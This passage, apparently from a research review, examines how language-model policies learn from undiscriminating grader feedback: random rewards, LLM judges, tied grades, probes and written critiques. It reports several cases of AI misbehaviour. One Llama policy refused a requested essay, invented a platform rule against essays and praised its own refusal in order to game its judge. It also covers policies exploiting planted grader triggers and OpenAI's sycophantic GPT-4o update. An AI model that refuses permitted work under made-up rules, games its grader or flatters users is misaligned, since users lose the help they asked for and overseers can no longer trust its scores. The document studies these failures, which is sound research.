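| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material. Both checkpoints had the same number of wrong responses that happened to receive a reward, so that number can't explain the difference. Memorized test problems can't easily explain the gains either, because the problems were synthetic.

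In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a slightly later checkpoint, which started at 20.5% on real problems. When the prompt still asked for a solution to a math problem and specified the answer format, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. When the prompt was entirely random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Even without a real problem, an instruction to do mathematics was evidently enough to bring out behavior that random rewards could reinforce.

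The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. In a separate set of ordinary GRPO runs, the first mid-training checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of that. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three. To pick the best run, a developer has to test the runs on problems with known answers, which supplies the information that the random rewards lacked.

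These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Contamination is the most convincing explanation for the size of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and Shao and colleagues now write that large gains from random rewards may not reflect genuine improvements in capability. But it doesn't explain the OLMo 2 results. In both cases, random rewards seem to strengthen something the model could already do, such as recalling an answer, writing code or following a format. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their model may only have become more consistent at producing answers it could already reach.

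### Random rewards that do harm

A model's existing habits can also be bad. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on just 100 mathematics prompts. The model became slightly more certain of its responses, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%. Its scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points.

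When they used 10,000 prompts covering many subjects, the model's predictions became less certain instead, and after about 400 steps its scores collapsed on all three benchmarks. A broad set of prompts also nearly eliminated Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on mathematics. The researchers attribute the difference to the breadth of the prompts, but the broad sets were also 100 times larger, so the amount of repetition could be responsible too.

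This counts against the argument that random errors cancel out and leave the policy roughly where it started. The errors cancel in the average first update, but repeated updates can still erode the model's knowledge or exaggerate its existing habits.

### What carries over to constant praise

Random rewards differ from constant praise because they arbitrarily give different scores to responses to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues also tested a constant reward by setting the probability of a reward to zero. The model didn't change, as the mathematics predicts.

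However, real templated feedback usually contains a few stray marks. Another of their runs closely resembles this, with the chance of a reward set to 1 in 1,000. In groups of 16 responses, the size Chen and colleagues used when copying their setup, every response would get the same reward about 98.4% of the time. Almost all the other groups would contain a single rewarded response, with an advantage of 3.87. Qwen still improved substantially, though the speed of improvement varied with the chance of a reward. A grader that gives almost every response the same mark can therefore change a policy as much as one that assigns marks by coin toss.

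The size and direction of the effect are much less likely to carry over. The gains occurred mostly in mathematics, on base models that already had a better method that training could bring out. Shao and colleagues found that models already trained with reinforcement learning barely improved under nearly all of the rewards. A chat model may have no comparable shortcut for answering open-ended questions.

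More importantly, a judge's stray marks can depend on the response, unlike coin tosses. The judge reads the response before marking it, so if something in the text raises the mark, the policy can learn to produce more of it.

### When taste explains the differences that remain

A simple model of a grade shows how a slight preference can come to dominate training. Suppose

$$r = a\,q + b\,s + \text{noise},$$

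where $q$ is the quality of a response and $s$ is some feature of its style, such as length. Both are measured relative to other responses in the group, in standard deviations, and are unrelated to each other. The noise has a standard deviation of $\tau$. After GRPO's normalization, the correlation between a response's advantage and its style is roughly

$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+\tau^2}}.$$

Suppose a judge adds 0.1 marks for each standard deviation of length, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 marks. If it also adds a full mark for each standard deviation of quality, the advantage has a correlation of only 0.10 with length and 0.99 with quality. If it instead adds only 0.05 marks for quality, the correlation with length rises to 0.67 and the correlation with quality falls to 0.33. The weight on length is the same in both cases, but length has more influence in the second because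 quality affects the score much less.

A grader's taste, unlike noise, pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that improvements in reward during reinforcement learning from human feedback came largely from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement they had measured from the full method.

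Whether a policy learns to exploit a grader's mistake depends partly on how often it already produces the trigger for that mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automated graders, describes an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted such mistakes in arithmetic training. With accurate rewards, the policy reached 85.6% accuracy. When wrong answers also earned a reward if they began with the polite opener "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The loss depended on how common the trigger was at the start and how much advantage it brought. The policy didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small.

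These planted errors gave wrong answers full credit, so they were far stronger than a half-mark preference for a friendly tone. But they explain why a small, reliable bias can be more dangerous than a larger random error. Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that random grading errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may stall it or cause a collapse.

#### Training against an LLM judge

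Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested training with a language model as the judge on tasks that have no single right answer. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three policies against each smaller judge and tracked how gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' outputs.

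Most policies trained by judges that gave a score immediately eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Over the same period, their scores from gpt-oss-120b first rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either.

These judges' feedback became templated only during training, because the policy moved towards responses that always got a 9. On ordinary responses, the largest judge agreed closely with gpt-oss-120b, scoring about 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A grader that distinguishes well between responses in a test before training may therefore stop doing so during training. Liu and colleagues calculated a decimal score from the judge's probabilities, so tiny differences could remain for GRPO to enlarge even after the whole-number marks had become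 the same.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before giving a score kept earning higher marks from gpt-oss-120b. But when asked for an essay on the habits that lead to success, a Llama policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal, in effect writing the grader's stock praise itself. The researchers inspected more than 100 of its responses and found this strategy in all of them. The policy also won about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

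This is good evidence that a policy can find and exploit a judge's weaknesses, but weaker evidence about the judge's tastes, because fake rules and evaluations trick a judge rather than match its preferences. The experiment didn't separate the effects of length, tone and flattery, so it can't show how much a mild stylistic preference would matter.

#### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

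In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user ratings can favor agreeable responses, and that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse. Standard evaluations and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

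This feedback was biased rather than empty, and the ratings mattered because users approved of some responses more than others, partly for the wrong reasons. The case is still relevant to templated grades, because weakening the signal that tracks quality gives more influence to whatever remains, as in the formula above. OpenAI didn't publish training runs that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

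### An experiment that would decide

The dispute between "learns nothing" and "learns the wrong thing" is partly about which errors graders make. In code generation experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, researchers used purely random errors to vary the grader's discrimination, measured as the true positive rate plus the true negative rate, minus 1. Policies learned more slowly as this measure fell, stopped learning at zero and got worse below zero. At 0.3, the final score was 14.6 with a grader that mostly erred by accepting bad programs and 16.0 with one that mostly erred by rejecting good programs. A grader without errors led to a score of 20.8. Accepting bad programs was therefore somewhat more harmful than rejecting good ones, but the overall pattern supports the view that models learn little from a grader that discriminates poorly.

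In the missing experiment, researchers would choose tasks where they know the quality of each response, then construct grades from that quality, a fixed preference for some style, and noise. From one training run to the next, they would reduce only the contribution of quality, keeping the average grade and the number of ties the same. If the policy only improved more slowly, undiscriminating grades would mostly waste effort. If its responses also became longer or more flattering as the quality signal shrank, the grades would be training the policy toward the wrong behavior, even though the grader's preference had not changed.

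An easier test could use a real judge's templated grades. Researchers would train one policy on the original grades and another on the same grades shuffled among the responses to each prompt. Shuffling keeps every tie and every stray 9 but breaks their connection to the text. If both policies ended up alike over many runs, the stray marks would be acting as noise. If only the policy trained on the original grades changed consistently, the marks must reflect a real preference, and researchers could use the known quality of the responses to check whether it was worth learning.

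## The view that the judge knows more than its grades show

Some judges that give nearly everything the same mark may still be able to tell the responses apart. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) uses the term "internal–output gap" for information that a judge computes but leaves out of its verdict. The paper examines whether a judge that gives a wrong verdict lacks the information for the right one or has it but doesn't report it. Developers can extract the information with fairly little effort if the judge has it, but otherwise they need a better judge.

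### Two responses that both get an 8

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Just before an LLM judge writes its grade, it has therefore given some probability to 7, to 8, to 9 and to every other mark. Developers usually keep only the most likely one. Suppose a judge reads two answers to the Everest question and assigns these probabilities:

| Answer | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely grade | Mean |
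|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (70 °C) | 10% | 60% | 30% | 8 | 8.20 |
| B (100 °C) | 35% | 55% | 10% | 8 | 7.75 |

Both answers get an 8, although the judge leaned towards a 9 for A and towards a 7 for B. Weighting each grade $k$ by its probability $p(k)$ keeps that difference:

$$\bar s = \sum_k k\,p(k).$$

For A, the mean is 7 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.30 = 8.20. A developer who uses the mean as the reward can favor A without asking the judge anything new.

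The mean also hides how certain the judge is, since a judge certain of an 8 and a judge split evenly between 7 and 9 both give a mean of 8. This loss seems small in practice. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tried subtracting a penalty when a judge put much of its probability on low grades, which raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point over the plain mean.

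### Reading the probabilities behind a grade

The same study compared the mean with the most likely grade, using four judges and two collections of response pairs with known preferences. The judges graded from 1 to 9, and a tie counted as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o graded each response on its own, without explaining its reasoning, the mean raised its accuracy on the RewardBench collection from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

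Ties account for almost all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean ranked the preferred response higher in 72% of those. Because a tie already counts as half a point, the expected gain from breaking ties is 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, and the observed gain was 4.0. Llama's most likely grades tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was right on 69% of those, which accounts for 6.7 of its 7.1 points.

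Having the judge explain its grade first made the mean less useful. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before grading, the standard deviation of its grade probabilities fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that the explanation follows one line of reasoning and removes the judge's initial uncertainty. Across the four judges, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean, but only 1.4 with the most likely grade. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with the mean, so most of the average improvement came from the three small judges.

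This is a problem for generative reward models, which always write a critique before giving a verdict. But the study used short explanations and models from 2024. Reasoning can also improve a verdict even while hiding how close the decision was, and in Liu and colleagues' training experiments, judges that reasoned produced better policies than judges that didn't.

Girrbach and colleagues, whose judges often gave tied grades on five- and ten-point scales, tested three ways to get finer scores. They averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned it. They also asked the judge whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Third, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on ten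 collections of response pairs. They broke ties between written grades at random.

| Judge | Written grade, 1–10 | Mean | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 | – |
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 | 78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 66 | 0 | 7 | 73 |

The mean improved three judges by 4 to 6 points and made Qwen3 14B 10 points worse. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, failed because it didn't follow prompts to answer with a bare number or a "yes".

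The results were just as mixed when 22 models answered the same 1,000 prompts, a setup closer to a GRPO group. Using the mean raised the correlation between Llama's ranking of the responses and GPT-5-mini's from 0.30 to 0.45. For Qwen3 14B, the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so a policy trained on those means would have learned to write slightly worse responses. Developers need to check each judge before using its probabilities as rewards.

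Probes worked even for the two judges whose probabilities were unreliable. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models scoring summaries. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features, and found that a few features distinguished high-scoring from low-scoring summaries on each criterion. Probes using a few dozen features usually agreed with expert ratings better than the judge's own scores did.

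However, a successful probe is weaker evidence than a successful mean for the claim that the judge "knows" which response is better. Researchers train probes on examples of good and bad responses, so some of a probe's skill may come from those examples. Activations also contain much of the text the judge has read, so a powerful enough probe could do the judging itself. Simple probes like those in both studies reduce this risk.

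Girrbach and colleagues also trained probes without preference labels, by treating a strong model's responses as good and a weak model's as bad. These did about as well as the probes trained on labels, though they may partly have learned to recognize the strong model's style. Phi-4's label-trained probe was right on 88% of pairs in one collection, compared with 59% for the written grades, but on RewardBench it was right on 76%, compared with 83% for the grades.

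#### Does a finer score train a better policy?

Most of this research only measures agreement with known preferences. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) also trained policies. They had a judge score several models' answers to 5,000 questions and used the scores to choose preferred and rejected answers. They trained two small models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy without a separate reward model. One version used grades from 1 to 5, and the other used the mean over a 100-point scale.

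The finer scores raised the Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 24.2%, and the Qwen policy's from 15.1% to 18.8%. Correcting for answer length cut the gains from 3.2 and 3.7 points to 1.4 and 1.7. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from longer answers, as one would expect if the finer scores passed on the judge's preference for length as well as its assessment of quality. The experiment also changed the scale and the readout together, so it can't show which of them helped.

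*TrustJudge* also reports that the finer scores conflicted less often with the same judge's direct comparisons. With Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. But this rate counts tied scores as a conflict whenever the comparison picks a winner, so even breaking ties at random would lower it.

### Changing the scale

Giving the judge more numbers to choose from doesn't reliably help unless the developer also reads its whole probability distribution. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced their 9-point scale with a 99-point one, ties between GPT-4o's most likely grades rose from 17% of pairs to 20%, and its accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Llama's ties fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy hardly changed. The finer scale worked much better when the grade was the mean of the distribution, rounded to a whole number. GPT-4o's rounded means tied on only 3% of pairs, compared with 16%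 on the 9-point scale.

Other researchers have looked for the scale on which judges agree best with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on three scales. They compared the students' average scores with the models' using intraclass correlation, which is high only if the scores themselves match, not just their order. Agreement was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

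The raters could use fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale didn't limit them to six marks. The best scale was 0–10 for MT-Bench answers and 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are, but with only 25 items per task, some of these differences could easily be chance. More importantly for training, GRPO removes any uniform shift or stretch in the marks, so a scale that only shifts or stretches a judge's marks closer to human ones doesn't give the policy any more to learn from.

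*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied only the range of numbers in the judge's prompt. On a 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top mark in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations of its own answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common mark was 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100. Scores fell although the answers were the same, apparently because the model tends to give a round number near the top rather than the actual maximum.

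Telling the judge to give 7.2 to a fully correct or excellent answer removed most of this distortion on a set of mathematics problems. The share of converted scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. But neither scale became better at separating responses, and the judge now gave the maximum to 95.4% of the answers.

Judges differed widely in how well their scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. On science and mathematics questions with known answers, counting ties as half, GPT-5.4 scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only 70% of the time.

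### Comparing responses directly

A judge that has to choose between two responses can't score them the same. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two Gemini models assessed 2,046 descriptions of what happened next in a simulated spacecraft landing. The simulator supplied the true value of each outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger judge, gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs the researchers needed to compare were tied. When it ranked descriptions together, only 2.7% of the pairs tied.

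Flash ranked the descriptions 1.4 percentage points more accurately than the weaker Flash-Lite, but scored them 1.8 points less accurately. As the view predicts, Flash's greater ability did not show in its scores.

However, a comparison can also give the judge new information, because it has a second response to read. A judge that misses a wrong boiling point in one answer may catch it when the second gives a different figure. Success in comparisons therefore doesn't prove that the judge had this information when it graded each response alone.

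Weaker judges may not be able to use the extra material. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o was right on 90.5% of pairs when it compared responses, up from 88.0% when it graded them separately and the mean grades were used. Llama 3.1 8B did worse when comparing, with at most 74.2% right, down from 79.3% with mean grades.

#### Forced choices between equals

Judges that compare two responses directly tend to pick a winner even when both meet the criterion equally well. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. They told the judges to assess only whether each response followed the instructions. Four judges gave both responses the same score in 85–93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2–7% when comparing them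 directly, although the prompt allowed ties.

In another test, the researchers took the response that a judge had ranked lower and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. This change in style reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on scoring each response separately.

Separate scores may look robust here partly because they rarely change. But Tripathi and colleagues also paired good responses with ones that broke the formatting instructions. When the worse response was more assertive, two large judges became much less accurate in comparisons, while the accuracy of their separate scores held steady. A judge that consistently prefers the more assertive of two equal responses teaches the policy in training to sound assertive, whereas correctly scoring them as a tie does no harm.

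#### Order and cost

The order of the responses also affects comparisons. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order in a set of deliberately difficult pairs. This changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and 12–15% of those from several MiniMax models.

Developers often ask for a verdict with the two responses in each order and record a tie if the verdicts disagree, which brings back the ties they were trying to avoid. Adding the probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner works better, because it accounts for how strongly the judge favored one response each time. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's study, this raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% when the judge could also choose a tie.

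Comparing every pair of responses in both orders takes $G(G-1)$ calls for a group of $G$ responses. A group of eight takes 56 calls, compared with eight for separate grades, and a group of 16 takes 240. The verdicts can also be contradictory, with A beating B, B beating C, and C at least matching A. Tripathi and colleagues found such contradictions in 7.6% of cases with Llama 3 70B and 10.8% with the 8B version. Ranking the whole group takes only one call, and GPT-4o did this more accurately than it graded single responses on MT-Bench. But direct ranking was the most sensitive to order of the list formats that Wang, Zhang and Choi tried.

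### Asking again, or asking more judges

When a model's probabilities are hidden, developers can estimate the mean grade by asking for a grade many times and averaging the results. In the worked example, with one sampled grade per answer, A would score higher 48% of the time and B 12.5%, with ties in 39.5% of cases. Averaging 16 independent samples for each answer would put A ahead about 97% of the time. If the judge reasons before grading, repeated sampling also covers different lines of reasoning, so it can restore some of the uncertainty that a single explanation removes.

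A majority vote over repeated samples can settle close calls, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated identical comparisons with two judges and found that about 14% of verdicts changed. On many questions the verdict never changed, while on others it was close to a coin toss.

Yang and colleagues measured this dependence by having the same model vote several times. The correlation between errors was 0.944–0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664–0.706 for MiniMax models. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ among $n$ votes into an equivalent number of independent votes:

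$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent ones, and a million votes would be equivalent to only 1.05. At the MiniMax correlations, five votes are equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4. In the experiment, going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

Using different models helps more, but less than the number of models suggests. The errors of the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style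 or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Unanimous approval from a panel is therefore much weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

### What a finer readout can't recover

Let $Q$ be the quality of a response, $Z$ the judge's activations after reading it, $P$ the probabilities it gives to the grades, and $G$ the most likely grade. The judge computes $P$ from $Z$, and $G$ comes from $P$, so the data-processing inequality gives

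$$I(G;Q) \le I(P;Q) \le I(Z;Q).$$

Taking the mean can recover some of the information lost between $P$ and $G$, and a probe can also recover some of what is lost between $Z$ and $P$. Neither can add information that the activations never contained. Rescaling the final grades can't even recover the information lost by keeping only the most likely grade.

Suppose a judge model fails to account for water boiling at a lower temperature on a mountain. It might give the wrong answer, 100 °C, a mean grade of 8.12 and the 70 °C answer 8.09, because the wrong answer has tidier paragraphs. The two would tie if grades were whole numbers, but with decimals, GRPO turns the 0.03 gap into a full-sized update that favors the wrong answer. A finer readout is therefore risky when the judge misses the errors that matter, because it removes the ties that kept the judge's preferences out of training.

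This also makes the number of ties a poor target in itself, since adding random decimals to the grades would remove them all. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the share of response pairs in each GRPO group that get identical rewards, but it also uses a stronger grader to score the policies after training.

### A test on tied grades

Researchers could use tied grades to test whether a judge has information that its grades leave out or simply can't tell the responses apart. They would collect pairs of responses to the same prompt that got the same grade, although independent evidence shows that one is better, and count how often a finer readout, such as the mean, favors the better response. A rate well above 50% means that the grades left out useful information. A rate near 50% means that this readout adds nothing, and a rate below 50% means that it would train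 the policy in the wrong direction.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found 72% and 69% accuracy on tied pairs, which is good evidence that some of the loss is in reporting. But much of the information is still missing. If the errors are evenly spread, 72% accuracy on a two-way choice provides about 0.14 of a possible 1 bit, and GPT-4o's mean still favored the wrong response in more than a quarter of the ties.

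Training is probably a harder case than RewardBench, because all the responses in a group come from one policy and may share its mistakes. Developers should therefore run the test on their own policy's responses, using tasks where they can check the answers. They should also check whether, among the tied pairs, length alone predicts quality as well as the judge's mean does. Pairs in which the longer or more polished response is worse are especially useful. *Opening LLM Judges* points out that judges can score below chance on such pairs, so a readout that only tracks polish would fail on them.

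The test should cover each type of error separately, since a judge might detect a wrong figure but miss a skipped step in a proof. If the mean fails on some type of error but a simple probe succeeds, the information is in the activations but doesn't reach the grade. If both fail but direct comparison succeeds, the judge probably needs a second response to compare with the one it is grading. If all three fail, the judge needs outside help, such as a reference answer, or the developers need a different judge.

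## The view that specific written criticism supplies what grades leave out

Even a perfectly accurate grade shows only how good a response was, not what to change. If all eight answers in a group make the same mistake, GRPO has nothing to learn from an accurate grader, but a comment that names the mistake would at least point to the correction. Supporters of this view therefore want developers to train on specific criticism instead of trying to extract more information from grades. If they are right, a policy should learn more from criticism of its own mistakes than from a stock phrase in the same position.

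### Changing only the words of the critique

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested this almost directly. In their method, a small student model answers a problem. A larger teacher model writes a critique of that answer and then a refined answer. The student trains to produce the refined answer $\hat y$ when its prompt contains the problem $x$, its own first answer $y'$ and the critique $c$, which means minimizing

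$$-\log S_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y', c),$$

where $S_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to the refined answer. After training, the student sees only the problem. The idea is that practice in repairing flawed answers will also improve the answers it writes without help.

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers made three versions of a training set of about 10,000 problems, all with the same first answers and refined answers. One version kept the teacher's critiques, and another replaced them with real critiques of unrelated problems. The third replaced every critique with the same two sentences: "The answer is incorrect. Please review and provide a corrected solution." The researchers trained the student three times on each version, with different random seeds. The table shows the student's average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of competition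 mathematics problems.

| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the answer | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Same sentence every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Specific, but about another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |

Specific, relevant critiques did best on all three benchmarks, as the view predicts, but the gaps are small. The lead over the stock sentence was two problems per run on AMC23, which has 40 problems, and between one and two on AIME24, which has 30. Three seeds guard against one lucky training run, but every run was tested on the same few problems. On GSM8K, an easier set, the three versions scored within 0.2 points of each other because the student already got about 85% right before training.

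The student still learned when trained with the stock sentence. Before training, the student scored 50.6% on MATH-500, 22.5% on AMC23 and 3.3% on AIME24, so about two-thirds of the improvement on MATH-500, and about half on the other two, occurred without specific criticism. Much of the improvement evidently came from the refined answers.

However, the teacher wrote all of those refined answers after reading its own specific critiques, even the answers that the researchers later paired with the stock sentence. So the experiment measures what a critique adds when a good refined answer is already available. An evaluator that could only produce stock phrases might also have written worse refined answers. The stock sentence was also a rejection, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of stock praise.

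#### Critiques of correct answers

If specific criticism depends on finding mistakes, it may become less useful as the policy improves. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b rate 20,000 of the teacher's critiques from 1 to 5 for informativeness. Critiques of wrong answers averaged 4.36, and 42.3% of them scored a 5. Critiques of correct answers averaged 3.71, and only 4.2% scored a 5. Differences in length didn't explain the gap.

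Part of this gap comes from the definition, since a critique had to identify an exact error and suggest a fix to earn a 5, which is impossible when the answer contains no error. The gap was smaller for specificity, which measured whether the critique referred to particular steps or quantities and averaged 4.51 for wrong answers and 4.16 for correct ones.

Critiques of correct answers, though less informative, were at least as useful for training as critiques of wrong answers. With 25,000 examples, the student averaged 38.6% across the benchmarks when all the critiques were of correct answers, 36.8% when all were of wrong answers, and 39.9% with an even mixture. Detailed confirmation that a step is right may teach the student something, but the problems it already solved probably also differed in difficulty from those it got wrong.

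### A reward model that learns from written feedback

Mistakes in mathematics are relatively easy to point out. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks with no answer to check, and used written feedback to train the reward model instead of the policy.

In Ye and Benton's main experiment, the policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of a story and then scoring it out of 100. Because real experts couldn't read every story from a training run, a second copy of Qwen3-8B learned to imitate the expert and supplied the rewards. Every few hundred steps, they collected expert feedback on the policy's latest stories and used it to update this reward model.

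For comparison, they trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, using roughly 100,000 expert judgments. This raised the average score by 39 points, which they treated as the most that training could achieve. They then measured what share of this gain other methods recovered with fewer expert judgments. An untrained Qwen3-8B grader recovered 8%. When the reward model learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessments, the policy recovered the entire gain with a third of the expert judgments, and about 80% with a twentieth.

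The researchers trained another reward model on as much expert data as in the run that recovered the entire gain, but used only the scores. After every update, the policy over-optimized against this model within 200 steps, meaning that its stories earned higher rewards while the expert's opinion of them fell. The reward model trained on the written assessments remained reliable through 800 steps between updates.

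Ye and Benton also tried the reverse, keeping the expert's comments and discarding its scores. The reward model wrote its own assessments and scores with the comments in its prompt. They then trained it to produce the same assessments and scores without seeing the comments. This recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as training on both comments and scores with an equal amount of data. The scores evidently added little to the comments.

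The score-only model output a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first, which weakens the comparison. Some of their advantage may come from reasoning before scoring, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, regardless of what the expert wrote. A reward model that reasons but learns only from the expert's scores would help separate the two explanations.

The main result held on a second task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Written feedback recovered the full gain of 18 points with a tenth of the expert judgments. But Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and the model that supplied the feedback also judged the results. The study therefore shows that written feedback can efficiently transfer an expert model's preferences, but it doesn't show that human readers would like the stories better.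 The expert's instructions asked for detailed reasoning, so its feedback was far from templated.

### Training a policy to earn a particular comment

Developers can also do without both the grade and the reward model. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* trains what it calls a feedback-conditional policy, in five steps:

1. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight answers to each problem. The researchers drop any problem on which all eight are right or all eight are wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
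2. GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, comments on each answer.
3. The researchers put each comment in front of its problem and train the model to produce the answer that received it. The model can learn from bad answers too, because the comments mark them as bad.
4. The researchers put a favorable comment in front of new problems, and the model writes answers to match. GPT-5-nano comments on these, and the model trains on each answer together with the comment it actually received. This step repeats.
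5. When the model is tested, every problem comes with a favorable comment in front.

Bayes' rule shows what the third step teaches. If training works perfectly, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$ when it sees comment $f$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x,f) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{p(f\mid x,y)}{p(f\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $p(f\mid x,y)$ is the chance that the evaluator makes this comment about this answer, and $p(f\mid x)$ is the average of that chance over the starting model's answers. An answer becomes more likely only if the evaluator makes the comment about it more often than about the average answer.

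Suppose the starting model gives the correct boiling point on Everest 20% of the time. If the evaluator writes "correct and clear" on 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, asking the model for an answer that would get that comment raises accuracy to 69%. If the evaluator writes "clear, comprehensive and helpful" on 95% of both, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and accuracy stays at 20%. With the lenient judge from the mutual-information example, asking for an answer that would be approved raises accuracy only to 24%.

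Giving every answer the same praise therefore reproduces the starting model. But a few distinctive comments could be enough to help, even if the rest are stock praise. If the evaluator writes "accounts for the low air pressure" on about half of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones, asking the model for answers that fit that comment would raise accuracy to 93%. Only about 11% of the training examples would include the comment, so the training set would need to be large enough for the model to learn what it means.

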